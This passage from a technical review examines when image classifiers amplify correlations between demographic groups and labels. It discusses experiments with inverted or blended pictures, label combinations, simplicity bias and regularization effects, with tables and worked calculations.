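The two papers' different units can't be the whole explanation. Tokas and colleagues score the attacker by inverse cross-entropy instead of accuracy. An attacker who is right 74.8% of the time and always 74.8% confident would score 1.77, and one who is right 53.2% of the time, with matching confidence, would score 1.45. The 2018 result would therefore become a difference of about 0.32, or 32 when multiplied by 100, as scores are in the revised paper. A badly overconfident attacker could score lower, but a difference that large should normally remain visible.

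The attacker's input is a more plausible cause. If Tokas and colleagues gave their attacker hard predictions, it couldn't use gender cues in the logits, and a result near zero would mean most of the 21.63 points came from those cues. The revised paper doesn't state which input they used, and the networks also differ, so the conflict remains open. Running both kinds of attacker on the same classifier could probably resolve it.

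### Combinations of labels

Balancing each label separately can also leave combinations of labels unbalanced. In imSitu, most people unloading something are men, and so are most people indoors. Yet most people unloading something indoors are women, typically with laundry or dishes. Combinations of labels are common in COCO, where 78.8% of pictures have more than one label.

Zhao, Andrews and Xiang demonstrated the effect with the handwritten digits and white corner pixels that they had also used to show how opposite shifts cancel. They assigned the digits to two arbitrary groups and balanced each of three corner pixels between them, but not the combinations:

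| White pixels | Share in group 1, training data | Share in group 1, predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Top left and bottom left | 80% | 92% |
| Top left and top right | 49% | 50% |
| Bottom left and top right | 80% | 99% |
| All three | 94% | 100% |

The measures for single labels gave zero, although the network had strengthened three of the four associations. This is the clearest demonstration that a classifier can amplify when every label is balanced. The association was already in the training data, but counting labels one at a time did not reveal it. The case is artificial, built so that combinations of labels were the only useful clue.

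Their multi-attribute measure treats every combination of labels as a label in its own right and applies their unsigned average to all of them:

(1 / (number of groups × number of combinations)) × Σ |Δ|

They also report the variance, to show whether a few combinations account for most of the total. There is a version for each direction and a third based on the 2017 measure and its cut-off.

Zhao, Andrews and Xiang then applied the measure to real images. They balanced COCO and imSitu by repeating pictures instead of discarding them, which kept the training set from shrinking and brought each label's gender shares within 2.5 percentage points of one half. The version based on the 2017 measure gave 21.9 points for COCO and 9.4 for imSitu. For combinations of at least two labels, it gave 22.3 and 18.0. They conclude that combinations are a larger source of amplification than single labels.

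Tokas and colleagues object that such a measure can't register dampening. The original paper also reports the averages with their signs, which show how much this objection matters. For COCO, the changes average 21.9 points without signs and −16.3 with them, so increases contribute 2.8 points and decreases 19.1. For imSitu, the signed average is −2.4, with increases contributing 3.5 points and decreases 5.9. So most of what the measure records on these two datasets is dampening. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang acknowledge that they merge increases and decreases, argue that a large change in either direction is undesirable, and recommend reporting both kinds of average.

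Chance differences are a further problem, because they no longer cancel out once their signs are dropped. The measure includes any combination that occurs at least once with the group in both the training and the test set, and with dozens of objects, many combinations must be rare. If a combination is unrelated to gender and appears in five training pictures and five test pictures, the share of women will differ between the two sets by 25 points on average, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. COCO's 21.9 points are no larger than that. The measure also uses balanced training shares as its baseline, but the paper doesn't specify that the test pictures were balanced too. If they kept their original gender ratios, a perfect classifier would score above zero for common labels as well.

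*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) criticises the measure as unstable. Its variance exceeded 850 when the training data were extremely skewed, with a bias ratio of 0.99. The paper proposes a score that compares the predictions only with the true labels of the same test pictures, so that a classifier without errors scores zero, and that limits the extra weight given to rare combinations. For an ordinarily trained network, this score rose from 0.27 to 1.08 as the bias ratio went from 0.90 to 0.99. Like the multi-attribute measure, it counts annotated features, so neither would detect amplification that comes from unlabelled children.

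## Under what conditions does amplification appear, vanish or reverse?

In photographs of people, gender correlates with hair, clothing, children, kitchens and much else, and researchers can't vary one of these while holding the rest fixed. In a 2022 study, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem by editing pictures of objects to create artificial groups. This let them control how strongly the group was associated with the label and, in one experiment, how easy the group was to see.

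### A group made by inverting colours

Hall and colleagues used Fashion MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories. All the pictures are tiny, at most 32 pixels square. To get a yes-or-no label, they picked half of the categories at random and called them positive. In CIFAR-100, the positive half might include apples, buses and wolves. The researchers repeated this with 20 random splits and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals.

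A picture's group depends on whether its colours are inverted. The researchers inverted a share 1/2 − ε of the positive pictures and 1/2 + ε of the negative ones, where ε is a number between 0 and 1/2 that sets the strength of the association between group and label. At ε = 0.3, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones, so 80% of the pictures in normal colours are positive, compared with 20% of the inverted ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. At ε = 0 there is no gap, and at ε = 1/2 the group determines the label.

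Inversion is easy to recognise. A network trained only to detect it correctly classified 100% of the Fashion MNIST pictures and 96% of the CIFAR-100 pictures. Within each label, the pictures to invert are chosen at random, so no other feature is correlated with the group in the way that unlabelled children are in the kitchen pictures.

The classifiers were residual networks, a type of deep convolutional network, normally trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training images). Amplification is the directional measure's group-to-label score, which is again half the growth of the gap. The researchers calculated it from hard predictions on test images with the same ε as the training images.

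Two hypothetical networks help interpret the results. The first uses only inversion, predicting positive for every normal picture and negative for every inverted one. This widens the gap to 100 points and gives the highest possible score, 1/2 − ε. At ε = 0.3, the score is 0.2 and the accuracy is 80%. The second network ignores inversion and makes errors equally often on both labels. These errors weaken the association, so its score is −2ε times its error rate, or −0.06 at ε = 0.3 with 10% errors.

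### From no correlation to a perfect one

Hall and colleagues first varied ε, using an 18-layer network on Fashion MNIST and a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. They found no amplification at ε = 0, but this result is not very informative because the directional measure is always zero on exactly balanced data with one label per picture.

At intermediate values of ε, the networks consistently amplified the association on both datasets. Amplification mostly grew with ε until the gap had little room left to widen. On Fashion MNIST, amplification returned to zero at ε = 1/2, where the gap is already 100 points. On CIFAR-100, it peaked at a lower ε and ended below zero.

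Hall and colleagues conjecture that the value is negative because the CIFAR-100 network sometimes fails to recognise an inverted picture. The arithmetic largely supports this. At ε = 1/2 the score equals minus the error rate, so any mistake counts as dampening. A network that recognised 96% of the inversions and used nothing else would score −0.04.

### Larger and smaller networks

A network's capacity is roughly the range of patterns it can fit. Hall and colleagues varied capacity on CIFAR-100 by changing depth (8 to 110 layers), width (4 to 64 channels in the first layer) and weight decay (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻²), a penalty on large weights that lowers capacity as it increases. In all three cases, amplification was lowest at a intermediate capacity and rose when capacity was lower or higher.

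The paper conjectures different reasons why small and large networks amplify the correlation more than medium-sized ones. It suggests that a small network can extract only easy features, so it relies on inversion. A large network can extract the features of both the object and the inversion, and it may use inversion to become more confident, which training rewards. The paper doesn't test either explanation directly, for example by measuring how much each network relies on inversion.

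Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so the most accurate networks were not the ones that amplified least. Accuracy was highest at a weight decay of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and amplification was lowest at 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, both inside the range tested. Hall and colleagues conclude that developers may sometimes have to choose between higher accuracy and lower amplification. The two weight decays would be adjacent on a grid of eight values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², so the experiment may show only that the optima are one step apart. Subramonian and colleagues also find that an intermediate penalty can be best, though their theory concerns gaps in error.

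### Training data and overconfidence

Hall and colleagues trained networks on subsets of the CIFAR-100 training set, ranging from a tenth of the pictures to all of them. They used more epochs for the smaller sets so that every network received the same number of updates. Accuracy rose steadily with more data, but amplification was greatest for sets of intermediate size.

They find the decline in large sets unsurprising, since more examples let a network model the data more accurately. The decline in very small sets did surprise them. They conjecture that an overfitted network learns accidental patterns instead of the real association, and so can't amplify that association. This is a little hard to believe here, because even a tenth of CIFAR-100 contains 5,000 pictures, which is plenty to learn that inverted ones are usually negative. A simpler possibility is that such a network makes many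 errors unrelated to inversion, which dilute the association.

A smaller training set can raise or lower amplification. Wang and colleagues lost 73% of the pictures when they balanced COCO, and that loss could have changed the amplification they measured in either direction.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), which compares models trained on images and text together, also points to the importance of data. It measures accuracy on the group of pictures that a model handles worst, usually those where a cue points to the wrong answer. A larger training set was associated with higher accuracy on all three benchmarks, while a larger model showed no benefit on one of them, UrbanCars. However, worst-group accuracy doesn't measure amplification, and the study doesn't test for a decline at the smallest sizes.

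Hall and colleagues also checked whether overconfident networks amplify more. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins. They interpreted this standard score, called expected calibration error, as a measure of overconfidence, but it counts underconfidence in the same way.

Overconfidence was weakly related to amplification, so it is a poor guide to how much a network amplifies. Among small networks, overconfidence increased with capacity while amplification decreased, and among large networks both increased. As training sets shrank, overconfidence kept growing while amplification rose and then fell. As ε increased, overconfidence declined over a range where amplification mostly grew.

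### The first epochs

Hall and colleagues also measured amplification during training, using 50 networks of 110 layers each on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.3. Amplification was strongest at the start and declined as accuracy improved. It rose slightly each time they reduced the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the weights), most clearly after the last reduction.

They then split the test pictures by label and group. At ε = 0.3, 80% of the pictures follow the association, meaning they are positive and normal or negative and inverted. The networks quickly became accurate on these, but their accuracy on the other 20% was very low at first and improved slowly. The imaginary network that uses only inversion would be the extreme case of this pattern, classifying all of the 80% correctly and all of the 20% incorrectly.

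Hall and colleagues inferred that the networks relied on inversion first because this reduced their errors fastest, and learned to use the objects later because inversion predicts the wrong label a fifth of the time. They tested this by swapping the roles of inversion and object.

### Swapping label and group

In the swapped experiment, the networks classified pictures as inverted or not, and the group depended on the object. Only the task had changed, while the pictures, the network and ε were the same as before. If a correlation of this strength were enough to cause early amplification, the networks should have amplified it again.

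Instead, they dampened the association early in training. This is strong evidence that amplification depends on which of the two attributes a network has to predict. If a network can recognise inversion before it can recognise objects, its mistakes will not depend on the object, and this weakens the association.

The dampening largely disappeared later in training. Hall and colleagues attribute this to the networks starting to use the object as well, but becoming more accurate would have had a similar effect. At ε = 0.3, a network that ignores the object scores −0.06 with a 10% error rate and −0.024 with a 4% error rate. A network that makes few errors can't amplify much either, so the swapped task never left much room for amplification. The negative sign early in training is the informative part of the result, because the networks were then still making enough errors to amplify or dampen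 the correlation.

### Blending two pictures

Swapping the roles gives only two levels of difficulty. For a gradual version, Hall and colleagues replaced inversion with double exposures. They blended a "class image", whose category the network had to recognise, with a "group image" from one of two other categories:

I = η × I_group + (1 − η) × I_class

For example, the label might be whether the class image shows an airplane, while the group image shows a bird or a frog. At η = 0 only the class image is visible, at η = 1 only the group image is, and at η = 0.5 they are equally strong. The categories came from CIFAR-10, which has more pictures per category than CIFAR-100. Because ε again set how often each label appeared with each group, the researchers could use η to change how visible the group was without changing how well it predicted the label.

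When the group image was faint, the networks weakened the association. Their amplification scores began to rise past η = 0.5 and became positive at higher values of η. Hall and colleagues found this pattern for all three values of ε they tried. They conclude that amplification occurs mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the label.

The two ends of this curve follow from the design. At η = 0 the group isn't visible, so the network's errors can only dilute the association. At η = 1 only the group is visible, so the network can only predict the label from the group, which amplifies the association. The experiment was needed to show what happens in between, where the networks could use both pictures. The scores didn't jump at the midpoint, and the networks amplified the association only once the group was clearly more visible than the label.

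### How far accurate guessing explains the result

Earlier calculations showed that an accurate classifier relies most on a person's gender when the rest of the picture contains little evidence about the label. The blended pictures can be compared with that prediction, but the calculations assumed that the classifier could always tell the gender. Under that assumption, the most accurate rule either amplifies the correlation between gender and label or leaves it unchanged.

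*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives a formula that drops the assumption:

P(T | image) = Σₐ P(T | image, A = a) × P(A = a | image)

The probability of a label is an average of the label's rate in each group, weighted by how likely the picture is to belong to that group. If the group is obvious, one weight is close to 1 and the classifier can make full use of that group's rate. The group can't affect the answer when the picture gives no clue to it, because the weights are then the same for every picture.

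Let D again stand for how clear the evidence for the label is, in standard deviations between the two labels, and let G be the same quantity for the group. Assume that both kinds of evidence follow bell curves and are otherwise unrelated. At ε = 0.3, the most accurate rule then gives these scores, which come from the formula and not from trained networks:

| Clarity of the label (D) | Clarity of the group (G) | Group-to-label score |
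|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 3 | +0.08 |
| 0 | 4 | +0.18 |

The scores follow the same pattern as the real networks' scores. They are slightly negative when the label is clearer than the group, still negative when the two are equally clear, and increasingly positive as the group becomes clearer. So a network that used both cues accurately and then chose the likelier label would produce the blending result too, even without a special preference for easy features.

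The same reasoning accounts for much of what happens during training. At first a network can extract little evidence about the object, even from a picture that is clear to a person, so D is low for that network and inversion determines most of its answers. As the network improves, D rises and amplification falls. The left arm of the V also fits this reasoning if small networks are worse at recognising objects. The calculation also predicts that amplification peaks at a lower ε when the label is harder to recognise, as it did on CIFAR-100.

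In other experiments, something other than the clarity of the evidence must have affected amplification. Very large networks amplified more than medium-sized ones, even though they were more accurate. Very small training sets reduced amplification, even though they made the networks less accurate. Amplification also rose when the learning rate fell late in training.

One possible explanation is a real bias toward features that are easy to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it (its availability). Networks relied on available features more than their predictive value justified, and deeper networks did so more. That would fit the rise in amplification with depth on the right arm of the V, though the study measures reliance on features, not amplification.

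### The same swap with ten labels

Two years before Hall and colleagues, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) swapped label and cue on problems with ten labels in *Learning from Failure*. In one dataset, each handwritten digit had a typical colour. In another, made from CIFAR-10, each type of object had a typical kind of distortion. The cue matched the label in 99% of the training pictures, while the test pictures contained every combination of label and cue equally often.

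| What the network had to recognise | Misleading cue | Accuracy, unbiased training | Accuracy, biased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| Digit | Colour | 96.4% | 50.3% |
| Distortion | Object | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Object | Distortion | 80.0% | 22.7% |

When colours and digits were correlated in the training data, a network trained to name digits lost nearly half its accuracy, while one trained to name colours was almost unaffected. Nam and colleagues call the bias "malignant" in the first case and "benign" in the second, and conclude that a correlated cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the label.

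The experiment shows that the difference between easy and hard cues also appears with more than two labels and with cues other than inverted colours. But it doesn't show amplification, because the test pictures lacked the correlation in the training data. Any network that relied on the cue would therefore lose accuracy, even if it only reproduced the training rates. The cue also matched the label in 99% of the training pictures, which left almost no room for amplification.

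Ease alone is not enough, according to *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022). In its experiments with coloured digits, colour misled the networks only when it was also correlated strongly enough with the digit. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) puts the two conditions into one inequality. In its model, a network learns the cue faster than the label's own features early in training if

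βˢ × (2α − 1) > βᶜ

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the cue and of the label's own features, and α is the share of pictures in which cue and label agree. If they agree in 80% of pictures, as at ε = 0.3, the cue has to be about 1.7 times as strong. At 99% it needs to be only slightly stronger.

### From inverted pictures to people

Hall and colleagues say in their 2022 paper that they don't know whether their results hold for more than two groups, and the slides for the conference talk on it list multi-class problems with real-world biases as the next step. The setup may also favour amplification. Images labelled "apple, bus or wolf" share no visual feature, so a network must learn each category separately, but it can identify the group from one simple property. No later study seems to have repeated the swap or the blending with real demographic groups and a measure of amplification,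 though several come close.

How easy a real group is to recognise depends on the group and the task. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age predicted the answer equally well. The networks tended to use ethnicity most, then gender, then age, and the order was similar across quite different architectures.

Networks recognise patients' groups much more easily in some medical scans than in others. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) tested this in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, results for such combinations range from 0.642 to 0.986, according to the *Primer*. When the group was easy to recognise, disease classifiers trained on biased data used that information and treated the groups very differently.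 This is the best evidence from real patients that the visibility of a group matters, as it did in the blended pictures. However, the study measured the harm done by biased data, not the growth of a correlation.

The threshold can also matter a great deal in such experiments. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) deliberately mislabelled mammograms from one manufacturer's machines, whose images a network can recognise. When most of the images came from these machines, the network's true-positive rate on them was 0.898 if the researchers set the threshold using correct labels and 0.518 if they used the biased ones.

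In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) came closest to varying ε with real faces. They took photographs labelled with seven facial expressions, estimated each person's gender and race with another model, and built training sets in which the share of a group, such as women or white people, in a category ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained 198 networks, covering two genders and five racial groups, with three repetitions. In some sets they changed a group's share across all expressions. In others they changed it only among happy faces, or in opposite directions among angry and sad faces.

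Linking a group to particular expressions in the training data affected the predictions more than making the group more common overall. Skewing two expressions had a stronger effect than skewing one. But every network was tested on the same ordinary photographs, which did not have the artificial correlations. The results therefore show that models learn a correlation from their training data, but can't show whether they amplify it.

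Studies that measure amplification on people have mixed results. When Wang and Russakovsky hid the people in COCO images, the group-to-label score fell below zero, as one would expect when a group becomes harder to see.

The rule appears to fail on imSitu. Telling women from men is presumably easier than choosing among 205 activities, yet all nine networks that Tokas and colleagues tested had negative group-to-label scores, eight of them between −0.0014 and −0.0017. As with the rare objects in COCO, scores this small can still reflect strong dampening, because an average activity makes up only about half a percent of the pictures.

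The number of labels may explain the difference. With two labels, the only mistake a network that relies on the group can make is to give the label more common in that group, which strengthens the association. With 205 labels, it can mistake one activity linked to women for another, which weakens the association between women and the correct activity. A test of the relative-difficulty rule with many labels would have to vary how visible the group is while keeping the activities the same.

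### Convolutional networks and transformers

Hall and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Biased Attention*, asked whether vision transformers amplify gender bias more than convolutional networks do. They collected photographs of chief executives, engineers, nurses and school teachers, and fine-tuned four networks of each kind on two training sets. One set had equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The other had nine men to one woman for chief executives and engineers, and the reverse for nurses and teachers. They compared accuracy on balanced test pictures.

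The skewed training set changed accuracy by 0.11 on average for the convolutional networks and by 0.17 for the transformers. Mandal and colleagues conclude that transformers amplify more, and suggest that this is because they combine information from the whole image. Their measure has the same limitation as the digit experiments, since it shows that the models rely on gender but not that they make the correlation stronger than it was in the training data.

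The two kinds of network also differed in how well they did the task. The paper gives each change in accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy after balanced training, which implies that the transformers started at around 45% and the convolutional networks at around 65%. Networks that are worse at recognising occupations have more reason to rely on gender, whatever their architecture. (This can't be the whole story, because the most accurate convolutional network, ResNet152, had the largest change among its kind.)

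On imSitu, Tokas and colleagues found no consistent difference between transformer-based and convolutional networks. They estimated how strongly the concept of gender influenced the activities that nine networks predicted. With unbalanced training data, the estimated influence was lowest in three transformer-based networks and highest in VGG16, which is convolutional. With balanced data, VGG16 was still highest, but one of those three, MaxViT, went from lowest to second highest.

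## What in training could produce amplification?

The most accurate classifier amplifies correlations when pictures are unclear, but this doesn't explain all the amplification seen in networks. By Proposition 1, a classifier shouldn't over-predict a class that makes up half of the data, yet VGG16 labelled CelebA faces "attractive" 7.7 percentage points too often. Some researchers have therefore looked for a cause in training, either in how much weight a model gives each clue or in the order it learns them.

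### Many weak clues

Leino and colleagues trace such surpluses to clues that are each only slightly informative. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, adjusts the model's weights in small steps that reduce its errors. They argue that gradient descent gives weak clues too much weight when there is too little data. If most of these clues point to the same class, their noise adds up and the model predicts that class too often, even when both classes are equally common.

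They demonstrated the effect on artificial data, half from each class:

| Features | Average in class 0 | Average in class 1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong feature | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Another strong feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 weak features | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A strong feature alone identifies the class 69% of the time, and a weak one 61%. The most accurate classifier using all the features together would be right almost every time. Leino and colleagues used gradient descent to train a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. It was right only 74.9% of the time and overpredicted class 1 by 24.1 percentage points. These figures imply that it misclassified about half of class 0 but only 1% of class 1.

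In further runs with 100, 500 and 1,000 training examples, the surplus grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training set grew. It appeared only when the features were noisy enough, and larger training sets required more noise. When the noise was very strong, the surplus shrank again because the model learned to ignore those features.

The surplus also depended on the training method. Two linear classifiers, logistic regression and the support vector machine, had the same consistent surplus when trained by gradient descent. Logistic regression had a smaller surplus, and in fewer settings, when trained on the same kind of data with a different algorithm (L-BFGS). A support vector machine trained with a specialised algorithm had little surplus. This is good evidence that the surplus comes from gradient descent and not from the data alone.

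### Weights or intercept?

The number of features pointing to a class can't be the whole cause of amplification. Multiplying a feature by −1 makes it point to the other class, but a linear classifier whose weights all start at zero learns the same weight with the opposite sign and makes the same predictions.

The artificial data make it hard to learn the intercept, the constant that the classifier adds to its weighted sum. The ideal weights are 1 and −1 for the strong features and 1/3 for each weak one. With these weights, the weak features add an average of about 333 to the sum in class 1 and nothing in class 0, so the intercept has to be about −167 to put the cut-off halfway between the classes. A classifier with ideal weights and an intercept of zero would predict class 1 too often by 23.9 points, almost exactly the surplus that Leino and colleagues measured.

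So the surplus could arise because gradient descent had not yet moved the intercept far enough, whether or not the weights were too large. This would also explain why other training methods did better. Subtracting 0.5 from every feature would test this explanation, because it makes the two classes mirror images. Training would then favour neither class on average, although every weak feature would still point to class 1.

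In real data, the surplus doesn't rise with the share of features pointing to a class. In the VGG16 network trained on CelebA, 50.2% of the features pointed to "attractive", and the surplus was 7.7 points. In a network that distinguished birds from frogs, 52.0% pointed to the over-predicted class, but the surplus was only 1.8 points. Two of the datasets without images showed an even larger difference. In one, 60.6% of the features pointed to the over-predicted class and the surplus was 1.6 points, while in the other, 50.4% did and the surplus was 47.4 points.

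These counts don't measure how informative each feature is, so they don't rule out the explanation. Removing features with little influence nearly eliminated the surplus on CelebA, but the procedure chose which features to remove by how much the surplus fell. If the surplus persisted as the training set grew, that would be stronger evidence against weak features as the cause. CelebA contains about 50 photographs for each of the 4,096 units in the network's fully connected layer, so a simple shortage of data is not an obvious explanation for its 7.7-point surplus.

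### From classes to women and men

As the painting example showed, a classifier can predict a class too often without widening the gap between women and men. The gap grows only if the excess is larger for the gender that already has the label more often, and Leino and colleagues don't report the excess by gender.

Their explanation could account for such a difference if the weak clues to cooking were more common in pictures of women. Hair, clothing and jewellery might each weakly predict cooking because more of the cooks are women. A model that gave too much weight to dozens of such clues, and too little to the pan on the stove, would rely on gender more than the most accurate classifier does. If this explanation is right, amplification should shrink with more training data, even if the pictures are no clearer.

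Hall and colleagues' training-set experiment is only a partial test, because their group cue was a single obvious feature, inverted colours. Amplification fell between medium-sized and large training sets, but it was also low in the smallest sets, where the problem of weak clues should be worst.

### The easiest pattern first

Amplification could also come from simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. *Position* (2026) summarises evidence that networks first learn how the classes differ on average, then how features vary together, and later more complex statistics. If a person's gender is easier to detect than the activity, a network could rely on gender before it has learned to recognise the activity. Amplification would then be strongest early in training, as Hall and colleagues found with inverted colours.

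*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) works out this process mathematically for a small network. Each example is a list of values, each +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two values differ and negative if they are the same, so neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is a cue that agrees with the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples, and the remaining values are noise.

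The first two values always determine the label, so the most accurate classifier would make no errors and would not need the cue. This separates simplicity bias from accurate guessing, which amplifies the correlation only when the evidence leaves some doubt.

The network learns the cue first. Early in training, its reliance on both the cue and the real pattern grows exponentially, but the cue gets a head start that increases with the number of values in the list. Soon the network bases its answers entirely on the cue. Most of those answers are right, and examples that the network gets right with confidence hardly change its weights, so it learns the real pattern even more slowly.

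LaBonte and Muthukumar don't report amplification, but it can be calculated from the accuracies they report. A network that always follows the cue amplifies as much as possible, as did the imaginary network that used only inverted colours, and has a directional group-to-label score of λ.

The paper's main theorem proves that when a cue has very few exceptions, the network still follows it after as much training as it would need to learn the real pattern if there were no cue. But the theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the lists get longer, and the amplification score shrinks with it. The proof that networks learn the cue first also covers cues with a fixed share of exceptions, where the score can be larger.

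For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a simplified model of a single neuron. The real pattern overtakes the cue after a time

log(√γ / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = log((1 − λ) / λ)

Here s is the initial strength of the real pattern, and time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. After this point, the neuron classifies the exceptions correctly too, and amplification falls to zero. Setting s to 0.01 gives:

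| Exceptions to the cue | True gap | Amplification score before the real pattern overtakes the cue | Time until it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 points | 0.20 | 11 |
| 10% | 80 points | 0.10 | 13 |
| 1% | 98 points | 0.01 | 59 |

So a weaker correlation leads to more amplification, but for a shorter time. In the paper's simulations of a whole network, the real pattern also emerged when exceptions were common enough, and the network eventually classified all kinds of examples correctly, though some of its neurons still responded to the cue. A network can therefore keep information about a group without amplifying the correlation in its hard predictions, which is another reason to be careful with leakage measured on raw outputs.

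The threshold also contributes to amplification here. While the neuron has learned only the cue, its confidence settles at 1 − λ, which is how often the cue is right. Its scores therefore reproduce the true association, and the amplification appears only in the hard predictions, as with the blurred cooks. The neuron is uncertain about a clear example because learning is slow, and the threshold turns that uncertainty into amplification.

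Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, develop a related theory for majority and minority groups that differ in size and variance. They find that a model trained on everyone can end up nearly the same as one that has learned only the majority's traits, and they derive a minimum amount of extra training needed to learn more than that. They call this neglect of minority-specific features "bias amplification", but it need not strengthen a correlation between group and label.

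### Simple, common or convenient for the optimiser?

Hall and colleagues' role swap supports simplicity bias, because networks amplified the correlation when inversion was the cue and dampened it early in training when inversion was the label. But inversion was also much more common than any object category, since half of the pictures were inverted and each category made up only 1% of them. *Position* raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones, although frequent patterns in natural data also tend to be simple. Researchers could test this with a cue that is easy to detect but rare. If networks learned it late, simplicity would not be the right explanation.

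The preference also depends on how the network is built and trained. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer training algorithm that learns different features at more similar speeds. The networks were trained to recognise digits in pictures where an added pixel also gave a clue to the answer. Gradient descent was better at learning the digit when the pixel was faint, but Muon overtook gradient descent as the pixel became brighter.

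*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. Networks with a standard activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) tended to rely on the digit, the simpler of the two. Changing that function could make the networks favour either half of the collage.

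Both experiments compared how well networks learned competing features. Neither measured amplification, but they suggest a way to test whether simplicity bias causes it. If it does, changing the training algorithm or the activation function should change the amount of amplification, even with the same images. If several such changes made networks rely less on the easy cue but did not change amplification, that would be evidence against the explanation.

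Another test is to vary the size of the training set. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels, made up of a rule and a list of corrections where the rule is wrong. A rule such as "inverted pictures are negative" is short, but if it fails for 20% of the pictures, the corrections take about 0.72 bits per picture. If a rule for recognising the objects needs no corrections but takes 10,000 bits more to state, it gives the shorter description only once there are about 14,000 pictures.

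The theory therefore predicts that networks shift from simple cues to complex features as training data increases, and Kasetty and colleagues found the same shift in networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark. This fits the decline in amplification that Hall and colleagues saw in large training sets, but it doesn't obviously explain the low amplification in very small ones, where simple cues should have the greatest advantage.

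### A penalty can favour a cue too

Training can make a model rely on a cue even when the model does not learn some features before others. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, has no order of learning because a formula gives its solution directly. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses how much such a model relies on a background that is correlated with an object, such as blue water behind a boat.

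In one thought experiment, an unrelated object is pasted onto the background of an image. If the model's output still varies with the original label, the model must be using the background. With more training examples than features and no regularization penalty, this reliance is zero on average. With the penalty that gives the lowest error on new data, it is positive, and a slightly larger penalty would increase it.

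This happens because a penalty on squared weights is smaller when the weight is spread over two correlated features than when it is all on one. A calculation with the paper's formula shows how this can amplify a correlation. In the calculation, one number describes the object and another describes the background. Both follow bell curves with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The correct answer depends only on the object number and is "boat" whenever that number is above zero. The gap in the table is the difference between how often the model predicts "boat" when the background number is above zero and how often it does when that number is below zero.

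| Effective penalty | Weight on object | Weight on background | Reliance as Bombari and Mondelli measure it | Gap in hard predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 33 points (the true gap) |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.063 | 43 points |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 52 points |

The penalty amplifies the correlation even though the object number is enough to determine every correct answer and the model has no preference for easy features. Reliance and amplification can also move in opposite directions. The largest penalty shrinks all the model's outputs, which lowers the measured reliance, but it also increases the background's weight relative to the object's, so the background changes more of the yes-or-no answers.

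Bombari and Mondelli connect this to simplicity. Models tend to rely more on the background when it varies mainly in a few directions, as a uniform blue area does. When they altered the backgrounds of real boat and truck pictures to remove this regularity, reliance fell. They also prove that a simple model of networks with far more parameters than examples behaves like a penalised regression even without an explicit penalty. In line with this, a two-layer network still relied on the cue when the penalty was close to zero.

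In Hall and colleagues' networks, however, amplification first fell as weight decay (the same kind of penalty) increased, and rose only at higher values. The mechanism could explain the rise but not the initial fall.

### When one group is easier to classify

Simplicity bias might also widen gaps in accuracy, if a network mostly fits the group that is easier to learn. Bell and Sagun measure this "difficulty amplification" with a ratio k, which is the accuracy gap between groups in a model trained on both, divided by the gap between models trained on each group separately. If the separate models' accuracies differ by 10 percentage points and the joint model's accuracy differs by 12 points between groups, k is 1.2.

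To create such groups, they combined pairs of categories from CIFAR-100. Their network, ResNet-18, could easily distinguish flowers from aquatic mammals but had trouble distinguishing medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They merged the two tasks, so that one label might cover flowers and medium-sized mammals, and the other aquatic mammals and carnivores. The flowers and aquatic mammals form the easy group. The two groups are the same size, and each contains both labels equally often.

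The joint network learned the easy group faster. It eventually classified all the training pictures of both groups correctly, but on new pictures the accuracy gap between the groups stayed wider than with separate training. Over 30 such tasks, k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller network. Bell and Sagun note that the simpler models performed poorly overall, so they may have failed on both groups about equally.

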